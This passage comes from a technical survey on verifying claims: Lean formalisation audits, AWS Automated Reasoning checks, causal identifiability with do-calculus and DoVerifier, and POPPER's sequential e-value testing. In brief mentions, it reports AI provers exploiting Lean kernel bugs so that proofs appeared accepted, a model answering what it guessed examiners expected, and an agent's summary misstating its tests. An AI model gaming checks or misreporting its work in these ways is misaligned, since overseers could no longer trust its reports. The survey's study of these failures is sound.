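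Whether a test exposes an error in the formula depends on the examples chosen. Under the shop's bonus rule, a shop that sells 520 and then 552 should get a bonus, and the shortened formula correctly gives it one. Only an example with a weak first month reveals the dropped condition.

### Human review of the formal statement

A specialist can compare the formula with the sentence, but specialists miss errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems that people had translated into Lean and reviewed. The team then ran three audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven others, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true.

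Reviewers can also apply different standards. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 labelled pairs of text and formal statement, requiring the formula to restate the text with only differences that a reader could see at a glance. Under this standard, 56 statements that earlier reviewers had accepted were relabelled unfaithful, and none that they had rejected were relabelled faithful.

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives reviewers evidence about whether a formal statement is faithful to the original text. The tool removes one premise at a time to test whether the proof still works, searches for counterexamples, and tests whether the premises contradict one another. On 1,527 labelled statements, 88 to 96 percent of its warnings were right, depending on which signs counted as warnings, but it found only 5 to 8 percent of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed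 were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the original text, so reviewers could find them only by comparing the two.

A sound review can also go out of date. If someone later redefines "qualifying month", a theorem that uses the term changes meaning even though its wording stays the same. ProofPatch records the definitions each approval depends on and flags the theorem for a new review when they change. In a test on real revisions to Lean's mathematics library, 118 of 12,898 simulated approvals needed a new review. Comparing only the theorems' wording would have missed 78 of them.

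### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that combines several of these safeguards. It tests a chatbot's answers against an organization's written rules, such as a refund policy or a staff handbook. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains how customers set it up. An, Bayless and colleagues describe and test the design in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

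Language models split the customer's document into passages and translate them into a *policy*, a set of logical rules and a list of variables. One rule might be that full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave. Customers can read the rules in English generated from fixed templates, correct the rules, and test them on sample questions. The service also uses a solver to generate test cases, and it warns about unused variables and contradictory rules.

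Each variable has a plain-language description, which AWS calls the most important factor in accurate translation. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "how long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" into 24. A better description specifies complete months and explains how to convert years to months. The variables also limit what the service can express. If the shop's policy had only one variable for monthly sales, no translation could include the two-month condition.

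When a chatbot answers a question, three language models each translate the exchange into premises and a claim. A solver compares the translations and gives each one a confidence score, the share of models whose translations support it. The default threshold in the research paper requires all three to agree. The service then tests the claim against the policy and returns one of these findings:

| Finding | Meaning |
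|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the premises entail the claim. |
| Invalid | They contradict the claim. |
| Satisfiable | They leave the claim open. |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with the policy, or its rules conflict with one another. |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree. |
| No translations | Some or all of the text matches none of the policy's variables. |
| Too complex | The text or the formulas exceed the processing limits. |

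With a correct policy, claim (b) would be "satisfiable", and the service would return one scenario where the shop gets the bonus and one where it does not. In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot tells a senior citizen that $35.40 is not enough for a park ticket. The solver showed that it could be enough, because buying discounted credits brings the total to $35.34. Without a solver, two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer.

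A "valid" finding covers only the text the models translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy accepts doctor's notes but has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return "valid". It would probably list the fake note as untranslated text, so users need to read that list as well as the verdict.

### What "up to 99%" measures

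In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The announcement does not define accuracy or name a test. The closest published figure is in the research paper, which reports 99.4 percent "soundness", defined as:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers tested)

An and colleagues ran each of 563 question-and-answer pairs about written policies three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The correct verdict was "valid" in 1,131 of these. The researchers made most of the faulty answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition.

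| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were right | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Three model judges agree | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 92.4% | 98.2% |
| LINC | 1 | 75 (6.6%) | 98.7% | 99.9% |

By this definition, a program that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Amazon's system approved only 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, but it also withheld approval from 85 percent of correct answers. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent. About one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, only slightly better than the rate for the three model judges, so most of its advantage in soundness comes from approving fewer answers.

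An and colleagues defend the measure because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often any given customer will get a wrongly approved answer. A refused answer can go to a human or back to the model, so a refusal does less harm than a false approval. That is reasonable for the company, but a customer who has just received an approved answer would learn more from the 94.4 percent figure.

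The translating models wrote the policies in this test without human correction. In a smaller test on an airline's refund rules, the team spent several hours correcting the policy, which raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0 to 45.5 percent and eliminated both false approvals. They mostly settled ambiguities, such as whether a passenger who travels despite a five-hour delay can still claim a refund. This test had only 62 cases, and the team had used some of them while correcting the policy.

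Since June 2026, the service has automated part of this work, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). Customers supply test questions, and the system changes the policy until it passes them. It can also rewrite variable descriptions that lead to ambiguous translations. A policy can still pass all the tests and mishandle a case that none of them covers.

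### Auditing machine-checked proofs

Lean's kernel does not check whether a theorem is worth proving, so careful users also check the material around the proof. They begin with the axioms, which are the statements Lean accepts without proof. The proof should use only the three standard ones. An extra axiom may be the desired conclusion, or a sign that someone left part of the proof blank.

The next check is for empty statements. An auditor replaces the theorem's conclusion with a false statement and tries to prove it from the same premises. If the proof succeeds, the premises contradict one another and the original theorem carries no information. An early version of one benchmark problem failed this check because it required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of a certain sequence, while its definition always counted 0 as a period.

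Lean's settings can also affect what an accepted proof shows. One option lets Lean accept the result of a compiled program, so a reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Another makes Lean treat an undeclared symbol as a new variable, so a typo can change the theorem without an error message. Older versions of Lean also had bugs that made some proofs appear accepted without a full kernel check, and AI provers have benefited from these bugs. Auditors therefore use a current version and recheck the finished proof with a separate program.

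Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated audits on five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Across 13 versions of these collections, with about 10,000 problems, the audits produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the program proved a fault, such as a false theorem or contradictory premises. These totals do not give an error rate, because the versions overlap, many warnings are false alarms, and half of the proven faults concern axioms in a single collection.

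Such faults can make scores too low or too high. After the team corrected 20 unprovable statements, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. Neither had solved any of the originals. In another collection, some translations were easier to prove because they were weaker than the original problems, and pass rates fell after other researchers repaired them.

A test from October 2026 shows which errors an audit can find. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built a system that plays unfamiliar puzzle games, infers their rules and proves in Lean whether a level can be won. They then planted errors in three of its models of the games:

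| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Invalid proof data | 12 of 12 |
| Mismatch between the Python and Lean versions of the rules | 3 of 3 |
| Reversed bound | 3 of 3 |
| Empty theorem | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong rule of the game | 0 of 18 |
| Wrong goal or wrong version of the game | 0 of 6 |

The kernel accepted the empty theorems, and only the separate audit flagged them. Neither check could detect a wrong rule, because neither compares the rules with the game. The same problem also occurred without planted errors. Two of six proofs that a level was unwinnable were valid for the rules the system had written down, but those rules left out moves that the game allows, so the system overestimated the minimum needed to win.

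A list of the rules that a proof depends on can help find such errors. The team gave Claude Opus 5.5 a model with one wrong rule, a valid proof based on that model, and access to the game. In 16 of 42 runs on one level, Claude found a move that contradicted the model. With the list, it succeeded in 29 of 42, almost as often as when the researchers told it which rule was wrong. On a harder level, the list raised the number of successful runs only from one in 21 to three.

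## Checking causal claims

To test claim (c), that the advertising campaign caused the rise in sales, a checker needs a premise about what affects what, which cannot be derived from the sales data.

### Why data alone do not settle the claim

Suppose the company has records of 100 months, half of them in high season. The campaign ran in 80 percent of the high-season months and 20 percent of the low-season ones.

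| Season | Campaign | Months | Months with strong sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| High | No | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Low | Yes | 10 | 3 (30%) |
| Low | No | 40 | 8 (20%) |

Sales were strong in 31 of the 50 campaign months (62 percent) and in 14 of the 50 other months (28 percent), a difference of 34 percentage points. But the company ran most of its campaigns in high season, when sales are better anyway. Season is a *confounder* because it affects both whether the company runs a campaign and how well it sells. The raw comparison therefore mixes the effect of season with that of the campaign, which is called *confounding*.

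An analyst can remove the season's effect by comparing months with and without the campaign within each season, then averaging the results, weighting each season by how common it is. With the campaign, sales would be strong in 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 percent of months. Without it, they would be strong in 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 percent. The campaign therefore accounts for 10 points of the original difference, and the season accounts for the other 24.

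Now suppose the numbers stay the same, but the first column records whether the shop was busy or quiet. The campaign brings in visitors, so it partly causes busy months. Comparing busy months only with other busy months would remove some of the effect the analyst wants to measure. If nothing affects both the campaign and sales, the right answer is the full 34 points. The two tables contain identical numbers, so no statistical test on them can show which answer is right.

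A causal graph supplies the missing premise. In the first case, its arrows run from season to both campaign and sales, and from campaign to sales. In the second, they run from campaign to both visitors and sales, and from visitors to sales. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Anyone using the first graph assumes, for example, that no new manager both advertised more and stocked the shelves better.

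### Setting a variable instead of observing it

The *do-operator* distinguishes observing that a campaign ran from deciding to run it. Let C mean that the campaign runs and Y that sales are strong. P(Y | C), the chance of strong sales in months when the campaign happened to run, is 62 percent. P(Y | do(C)), the chance if the company ran the campaign whatever the season, is 50 percent. In the graph, do(C) deletes every arrow into C, because the season no longer influences whether the campaign runs.

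A causal effect is *identifiable* if a single formula, applied to the available data, gives the right value in every situation that fits both the graph and the data. If the data include the season, averaging over the seasons is such a formula. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) states the definition of identifiability formally.

If nobody recorded the season, the company has only the 62 and 28 percent figures. These fit the table above, where the effect is 10 points, but they also fit a campaign with no effect if sales are strong in about 73 percent of high-season months and 17 percent of low-season months. No formula can return both 10 and 0 from the same data, so the effect is not identifiable, and the checker should report that. Without further assumptions, the data show only that the effect is between −33 and +67 points.

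This verdict is a refusal but not a contradiction, since the campaign may well have worked.

Even an identifiable average effect does not settle claim (c) as the note words it, because the claim is about one particular rise. Suppose the rise gave the shop a strong month in high season. Of every 100 high-season months, 70 are strong with the campaign and 60 without it. So between 10 and 40 of the 70 strong months would not have been strong without the campaign, which puts the chance that it made the difference in any one of them between 14 and 57 percent. A checker could therefore support "campaigns raise the share of strong months by 10 points" but not "the campaign caused this rise".

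### The three rules of do-calculus

To estimate an effect from records, a program must convert an expression containing "do" into one with only observed quantities. Judea Pearl's do-calculus, published in 1995, has three rules for this. Each rule applies only if the graph *separates* two variables, meaning that every path between them is blocked. Observing a variable blocks a path on which it is a common cause or an intermediate step. A path through a common effect is blocked unless that effect is observed.

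In the rules, y stands for the outcome, x for variables that someone has set, w for variables that someone has observed, and z for the variables in question. Capital letters name the same variables in the graph.

1. **Adding or removing an observation.** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W separate Z from Y once the arrows into X are gone. Suppose the advertising budget affects sales only through the campaign. Once the company has set the campaign, the budget adds no information about sales, and the rule permits dropping it.
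2. **Exchanging an action and an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W separate Z from Y once the arrows into X and out of Z are gone. This permits using records of Z in place of an experiment on Z.
3. **Adding or removing an action.** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W separate Z from Y in a graph with some arrows deleted. These are the arrows into X and into any part of Z that is not a direct or indirect cause of W. This permits ignoring an action that has no effect on the outcome.

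With s for the season, the rules give the calculation for the campaign:

- P(y | do(c)) = Σₛ P(y | do(c), s) × P(s | do(c)), by ordinary probability.
- = Σₛ P(y | do(c), s) × P(s), by rule 3, because running a campaign does not change the season.
- = Σₛ P(y | c, s) × P(s), by rule 2, because the season blocks the only other path between campaign and sales.

Every term in the last line comes from the table. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* notes that the rules are also complete, meaning that, together with ordinary probability, they can derive a formula for any identifiable effect. Software can therefore decide for any such graph whether an average effect is identifiable.

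### DoVerifier: checking a model's causal formula

A model may write a correct formula that looks different from the expected one. If the reference answer is P(y | do(c)) and the model adds the budget as a condition, a text comparison marks the answer wrong, although the two are equal by rule 1. In January 2026, He, Huang and colleagues presented DoVerifier, a checker for such cases, in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*.

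DoVerifier takes a causal graph, the model's formula and the reference formula. It applies every rule that the graph allows to the model's formula, then does the same to each new formula. If it reaches the reference, it returns the steps as a proof. Because it tries all one-step derivations before any two-step ones, it finds the shortest proof first.

The search is sound because it applies a rule only after checking the rule's condition in the graph. Without a step limit, it is also complete for the formulas it can write, since a finite graph allows only finitely many of them. But the work can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice the search has a step limit. A failed search then shows only that no proof exists within that limit.

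DoVerifier's language is narrower than do-calculus because each formula is a single conditional probability, with no sums or products. It could confirm the last step of the campaign derivation, which replaces P(y | do(c), s) with P(y | c, s), but it could not express the full formula that gives 10 points.

He and colleagues first tested DoVerifier on over 10,000 pairs of formulas, using random graphs with up to ten variables. They produced the second formula in each pair by applying one to four rules to the first. With a limit of five steps, DoVerifier recognized every pair as equivalent. This is good evidence that the code works. But as they describe the test, every pair was equivalent, so it could not show whether DoVerifier passes wrong formulas. The evidence that it doesn't is the soundness proof.

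The next test used CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of causal questions about small invented worlds, each with a known causal graph and a reference formula. Four small models answered the questions, and three methods graded their formulas: exact text matching, GPT-4o as a judge, and DoVerifier with a limit of 20 steps. The table gives the percentage of formulas that each method accepted.

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
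|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

Most of the additional passes came from formulas that differed from the reference only by using do(X) in place of X, in graphs where rule 2 makes the two equal. For two of the models, the judge accepted fewer formulas than exact matching did, so it must have rejected some that were identical to the reference. DoVerifier adds little for models that already write in the expected format, and He and colleagues acknowledge that some leading models now answer CLadder almost perfectly.

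DoVerifier can also give feedback without a reference answer. It inspects the model's own graph and formula and sends one message about a likely mistake, such as conditioning on a step between cause and outcome. After one revision, scores rose from 73 to 93 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 94 to 99 for Mistral, from 90 to 98 for Llama Instruct and from 84 to 87 for Gemma. The study did not test whether the models would improve by trying again without feedback, so part of the gain may come from the second attempt. The feedback also does not take the original question into account, so a revised formula can be valid for the graph but answer a different question.

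DoVerifier tests whether a formula follows from a graph, but it doesn't check whether the graph is true. If a model left out the arrow from season to campaign, rule 2 of do-calculus would make P(y | do(c)) equal to P(y | c). DoVerifier would then accept the comparison that gives 34 points, and its proof would be valid.

### Where the graph comes from

Some systems have a model propose the graph as well. The survey *Causal MAS* (2025) describes Causal-Copilot, which searches for a graph and estimates effects from tables or time series. Graph-search programs look for relationships that the data rule out. In the campaign example, all three variables are related to one another, so the data would not rule out either graph.

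Models are good at extracting a causal graph from a text that states it. In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), twelve models read invented stories about farming, health and other subjects, and recovered the graph almost without error. But the benchmark's generator checks that each story mentions every cause. The shop note omits season, so a model would have to supply it, which the benchmark does not test.

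### Models that run the estimation software

*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre et al., 2026) describes Netflix's oci-agent, which leaves the causal assumptions to a human analyst. The analyst writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. A language model then fills in a prepared notebook that runs established estimation programs, and critiques the results.

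The main method makes two predictions from the confounders: how likely each person is to receive the treatment, and what outcome to expect with and without it. With enough data, the estimate of the treatment's effect is right if either prediction is right. The method still assumes that the plan lists every confounder.

The notebook also checks whether fair comparisons exist. If the shop had run its campaign in every high-season month, there would be no high-season months without a campaign for comparison. The software therefore tests whether each person's predicted chance of treatment lies between 10 and 90 percent, and whether the treated and untreated groups are similar on the recorded variables.

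These checks can change the answer substantially. Netflix wanted to know whether a new kind of entertainment kept members subscribing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only the plan, ran a reasonable regression. With oci-agent, the same model produced an estimate one quarter as large. The critic flagged that the vast majority of members had almost no chance of trying the new offering. However, the true effect is unknown, and the second estimate covers only members for whom a comparison is possible.

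Chou and colleagues used a classic study of job training as a test with a known answer. A randomized experiment had found that training raised yearly earnings by $1,794. They replaced the experiment's untrained group with people from general surveys, and disguised the data so that the model could not recall the published result. A simple comparison with people from one of the surveys suggests that training *lowered* earnings by $15,205.

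Over 20 runs, oci-agent's median error was 52 percent with that survey and 19 percent with an easier one. When the model wrote its own analysis code, its error was often larger than the effect. With the harder survey, the critic gave its approval in only one run. On 231 simulated datasets, the 192 estimates the critic approved were significantly more accurate than the 39 it did not approve.

### What refutation tests can refute

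Once a program has an estimate, it can run *refutation tests*, which change the data or the analysis in a way that should have a predictable result. *F-DACE* (2026), a system that answers retailers' questions about their sales, uses three from the DoWhy software library: a placebo treatment, a random common cause and a random subset of the data. The raw difference of 34 points, which is wrong by 24 points, would probably pass all three tests.

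| Test | What it does | What a failure can reveal | Result for the raw 34 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo treatment | Shuffles which months had the campaign | The method finds effects in noise | Falls to about 0, as it should |
| Random common cause | Adjusts for an added column of random numbers | Irrelevant data change the estimate | Stays near 34, as it should |
| Data subset | Repeats the estimate on a random part of the data | The estimate depends on a few months | Stays near 34, given enough months |
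| Second estimation method | Repeats the estimate with other statistical assumptions | One method's assumptions do not fit | Stays near 34 if season is missing from both |
| Sensitivity analysis | Assumes a hidden confounder of a given strength | A weak confounder could explain the result | Depends on the strength assumed |

The placebo test cannot detect confounding because shuffling the campaign months breaks their link with the season as well as with sales. Adding the random column does not simulate a hidden confounder either, because the column affects neither the campaign nor sales.

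Researchers sometimes misread these tests. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) reports placebo effects of almost zero and concludes that the estimation is valid. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the same software but states that passing does not prove that the graph is correct or that the relationship is causal. It also treats an unexpected result as a reason for caution.

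Agreement between statistical methods cannot support an assumption they all share. *RAW* (2026) notes this limit in its own estimates of the effects of chatbot refusals, which it makes from logged conversations using four methods. All four assume that no hidden factor affects both the refusal and the outcome.

It therefore adds Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity analysis. Γ (gamma) is the factor by which a hidden variable could change the odds of treatment between two cases that look alike. The analysis finds the largest Γ at which the result remains statistically significant, and *RAW* treats 3 or more as strong. But in the shop's records, the odds of a campaign are 4 to 1 in high season and 1 to 4 in low season, a factor of 16. A result that remained significant up to Γ = 3 could still be due entirely to season, if season were not recorded.

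The analysis shows how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, and someone who knows the business must judge whether one that strong is likely. If the company can still run campaigns, it could choose the months at random. Season would then not influence when campaigns run, and the raw comparison would estimate the effect directly. A company that tests many possible causes of its sales would also have to allow for chance findings.

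### How models handle effects that are not identifiable

Leban and colleagues measured how often models recognize on their own that an effect is not identifiable. Their questions all come with data, but the correct response is to abstain when a question cannot be answered from the data. The programs DoWhy and y0 determined the correct verdicts from the hidden graphs.

On a 100-task exam whose mix of problems follows real studies, GPT-6 Astra rarely answered when it should have abstained. The other eleven models did so in 22 to 65 percent of the relevant cases. The table shows both kinds of error for six models on a harder exam of 200 tasks. The percentages are shares of the cases in which the model abstained or should have abstained.

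| Model | Answered when it should have abstained | Abstained when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.7 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3 | 3.4 |

Most of the unwarranted answers involved an *instrument*, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment. In one story, a subsidy leads some farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. A hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy can at most reveal the effect for farmers whose decision to irrigate depends on it, but the question was about all farmers. Most models answered that the average effect was identifiable. Claude Opus 4.8 reached this answer by assuming a linear relationship that was not in the story. Kimi K2.6's reasoning included the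 correct objection, followed by a guess that the examiners expected the textbook answer.

Kimi's guess had some basis, because one of the two worked examples in the DoVerifier study's prompt uses an instrument in the same way, to calculate the average effect of liking spicy food on cholera. The calculation needs an extra assumption, such as the effect being the same for everyone. So "not identifiable" always means not identifiable under the assumptions the checker allows. Leban and colleagues also gave no credit for bounds, although a range such as −33 to +67 points would be a valid answer for the shop.

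Models also abstained when a hidden confounder did not prevent an answer. Suppose the campaign affected sales only through the coupons it handed out, and season affected coupon use only through the campaign. The company could then use the *front-door* method to identify the campaign's effect without any record of the season, by combining the campaign's effect on coupon use with the effect of coupon use on sales. On the hard exam's 30 tasks with such graphs, the average pass rate was only 40.8 percent.

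Identification software could correct both kinds of error, given the right graph. The models in this test could run Python, but their listed packages included no identification software. We found no published measurement of what a model does when such software outputs that an effect is not identifiable.

The nearest evidence concerns flaws that models find themselves. In *CausalT5k*, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 1,000 cases containing a causal trap. In a typical case, golfers who use one brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience. The models named the trap in 77 to 91 percent of cases, but in 48 to 55 percent of all cases they named it and still endorsed the causal claim.

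A model that receives "not identifiable" from a checker might likewise repeat the verdict and still write that the campaign worked. Pushing models to refuse more often is not a good remedy, because they can end up rejecting valid claims too. In another of the study's tests, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96 percent of invalid causal claims but accepted only 40 percent of valid ones. A fixed template that prints the checker's verdict beside the claim would at least ensure that the reader sees the verdict.

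## Testing empirical claims against data

Claim (d) names the test behind it, but many claims in reports are broader, such as "customers prefer the new shop layout". A program can't look up or recompute a preference, so someone first has to work out what the data should show if the claim is true.

### From a general claim to a test

Suppose the retail chain introduced the layout in shops that it picked at random, so that confounding is unlikely to explain a difference. Testing the claim then takes four steps:

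1. Derive a measurable consequence. If customers prefer the layout, they should come back more often.
2. Choose data and a method. Loyalty-card records show how often customers return, and a t-test can compare the averages for shops with the old and new layouts.
3. Compute the p-value on the assumption that the layout has no effect, which statisticians call the *null hypothesis*.
4. Decide. A p-value below the usual threshold of .05 counts as a positive result.

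If the null hypothesis is true, this procedure gives a false positive at most 5 percent of the time. It does not set a similar limit on how often the test misses a real effect. With few shops or a poor measure, p could easily be .30 even if customers do prefer the layout, so a nonsignificant result does not show that the claim is false. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real effect.

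Choosing which consequence of a claim to test matters as much as getting the arithmetic right. For example, longer visits to redesigned shops might not show that the redesign is an improvement, because customers might be staying longer only because they can't find what they need.

### POPPER: evidence from several tests

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe POPPER, a system that uses language models to carry out these steps repeatedly for one claim. Its name refers to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a general hypothesis but never prove it. What POPPER tries to refute is the null hypothesis, so each success counts in favour of the claim. It works in rounds:

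1. A design agent (a language model with instructions for this job) proposes a measurable consequence and a test. It sees the descriptions of the available tables and the results of earlier tests, but not the data.
2. Another model scores how relevant the test is to the claim, from 0.1 to 1, and POPPER discards tests that score too low.
3. An execution agent writes and runs Python code to carry out the test and returns a p-value.
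4. A fixed formula converts the p-value into an *e-value* and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. POPPER accepts the claim once the product is high enough. Otherwise it continues until it reaches a maximum number of tests.

An e-value is never negative, and it averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, compare it to the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are at best fair, so the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can therefore check the total after every test and stop as soon as it reaches $20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent. Stopping at the first p-value below .05 can lead to a much higher rate,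 since five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23 percent of the time.

The general formula is e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers fix in advance. The published runs match κ = 0.5, which gives e = 0.5 / √p. Under the null hypothesis, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of 0.5 / √p is exactly 1. A p-value below .25 raises the total, a larger one lowers it, and p = 1 halves it.

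Suppose the chain runs three tests of the layout claim on separate groups of customers:

| Consequence tested | p | e = 0.5 / √p | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers return more often | .04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Customers rate the shop higher | .01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Customers complain less | .04 | 2.5 | 31.25 |

After two tests the product is below 20, so the evidence is not yet sufficient. The third test raises it above 20. Being able to stop at any time requires stronger evidence than an ordinary test at the 5 percent level, which each of these p-values would have passed. A single test would need a p-value of about .0006 to reach 20 alone.

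### How well POPPER works

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 claims from DiscoveryBench, which covers sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and research on science itself. They also used two sets of claims that a given gene regulates an immune signalling protein, one set for interleukin-2 and one for interferon-gamma. To create false claims, they shuffled the data columns so that the claimed relationships disappeared. They allowed a false-positive rate of 10 percent, which corresponds to a threshold of 10, and ran POPPER on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

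The table gives the results in percent. Its last two columns show the results without the relevance check, and with Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, instead of e-values.

| Claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False accepted, no relevance check | False accepted, Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | 63.8 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 31.1 |
| Interleukin-2 | 58.0 | 8.2 | 34.0 | 26.4 |
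| Interferon-gamma | 59.1 | 8.5 | 30.0 | 17.3 |

POPPER's error rates were close to or below the 10 percent limit. Fisher's method exceeded the limit on all three sets because it assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. The choice of model mattered just as much. With the same formula, POPPER accepted 78 percent of the false interleukin-2 claims when it used Claude 3.5 Haiku.

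POPPER also failed to accept about four in ten true claims. Its internal verdict for these claims is "insufficient evidence", which is accurate. But the prompt for the final summary includes an instruction to report "False" whenever the tests don't provide enough evidence, so a reader would see many true claims marked false.

Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians did some of the same interleukin-2 tasks as POPPER. Their error rate and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, and POPPER was 9.7 times as fast. The comparison covered only 18 tasks, nine of them with true claims, so it could have missed a considerable difference in accuracy.

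### Where the guarantee can fail

POPPER's mathematical guarantee requires that if the main claim is false, every consequence tested is false too. One published run violates this condition. POPPER accepted the claim that the gene LCP2 regulates interleukin-2 mainly because LCP2 is more active in immune tissue (p = .00008, e ≈ 56), but a gene can be active there for other reasons. In a run on another gene, RAB39A, the design agent rejected the same kind of test for this reason. The benchmark lists the LCP2 claim as true, so POPPER's conclusion was correct even though the test was invalid.

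Each p-value must also be valid given everything earlier tests revealed. In a run on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the same table of gene activity in different tissues. Three of them measured the same correlation in different ways: directly, after adjusting for another gene, and in comparison with random genes. If the correlation arose by chance, it would have lowered all three p-values. The four results (.031, .183, .028 and .056) gave a product of 20.9, but the first alone gave only 2.8. POPPER's remaining condition, that the decision to stop depends only on results so far, is easy to meet because the decision follows a fixed rule.

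The formula also doesn't check whether the execution agent ran the right test. For RAB39A, the agent was supposed to test whether nearby genetic variants affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. Instead, it looked up how strongly variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself in one type of white blood cell, and POPPER accepted a false claim. In an analysis of 128 failed runs, the most common problems were misinterpreted p-values (36 percent), ineffective tests (28 percent) and tests that did not follow from the claim (17 percent).

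The final report can also misstate the results. In the LCP2 run, the agent looked at a shortened list of genes, wrongly concluded that LCP2 was missing, and entered p = 1 for a test it never ran. The next test found no relevant interactions and also gave p = 1. The summary nonetheless described a "strong correlation" and "significant physical interactions".

Shuffling the data removes correlations caused by confounders as well as real effects, so the error rates measured on shuffled data do not show how often POPPER would accept a confounded claim. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) recommends POPPER's style of testing for AI-assisted research but notes that the system has so far only analysed existing databases, not run physical experiments.

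### Choosing the right test

An e-value calculated from a p-value is only as reliable as that p-value, and a model can correctly run a test that does not suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cancer research, where the question was whether the number of mutations in a tumour is correlated with the share of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still fitted a straight line. Those values dominated the fit, and the model reported a highly significant correlation. A test that uses only the rank order of the values, which limits the influence of extreme ones, found no significant correlation.

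To measure how often this happens, the team built P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task supplies a question and a dataset but not a method. The reference answers come from rerunning the original analysis, and experts reviewed them.

The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion at the 5 percent level, and how often its p-value was also close to the reference. If the reference is .03, for example, anything from about .008 to .05 counts as close. Hard tasks need specialized methods or contain deliberately flawed data.

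| Model | Easy: right conclusion | Easy: p-value also close | Hard: right conclusion | Hard: p-value also close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

On hard tasks, GPT-5.4 was right only slightly more than half the time, which is close to chance. Many of its correct conclusions also came with a p-value far from the reference, though this is not always a mistake, since several methods may be defensible for the same question. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

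Fisher-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-Coder further trained on simulated datasets for which the team knew the right analysis. The team first trained it on 3,851 worked examples by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then attempted tasks and received a reward that depended 90 percent on how close its p-value was to the reference and 10 percent on its conclusion. The team did not reward particular methods, because a poor method usually produces a p-value far from the reference.

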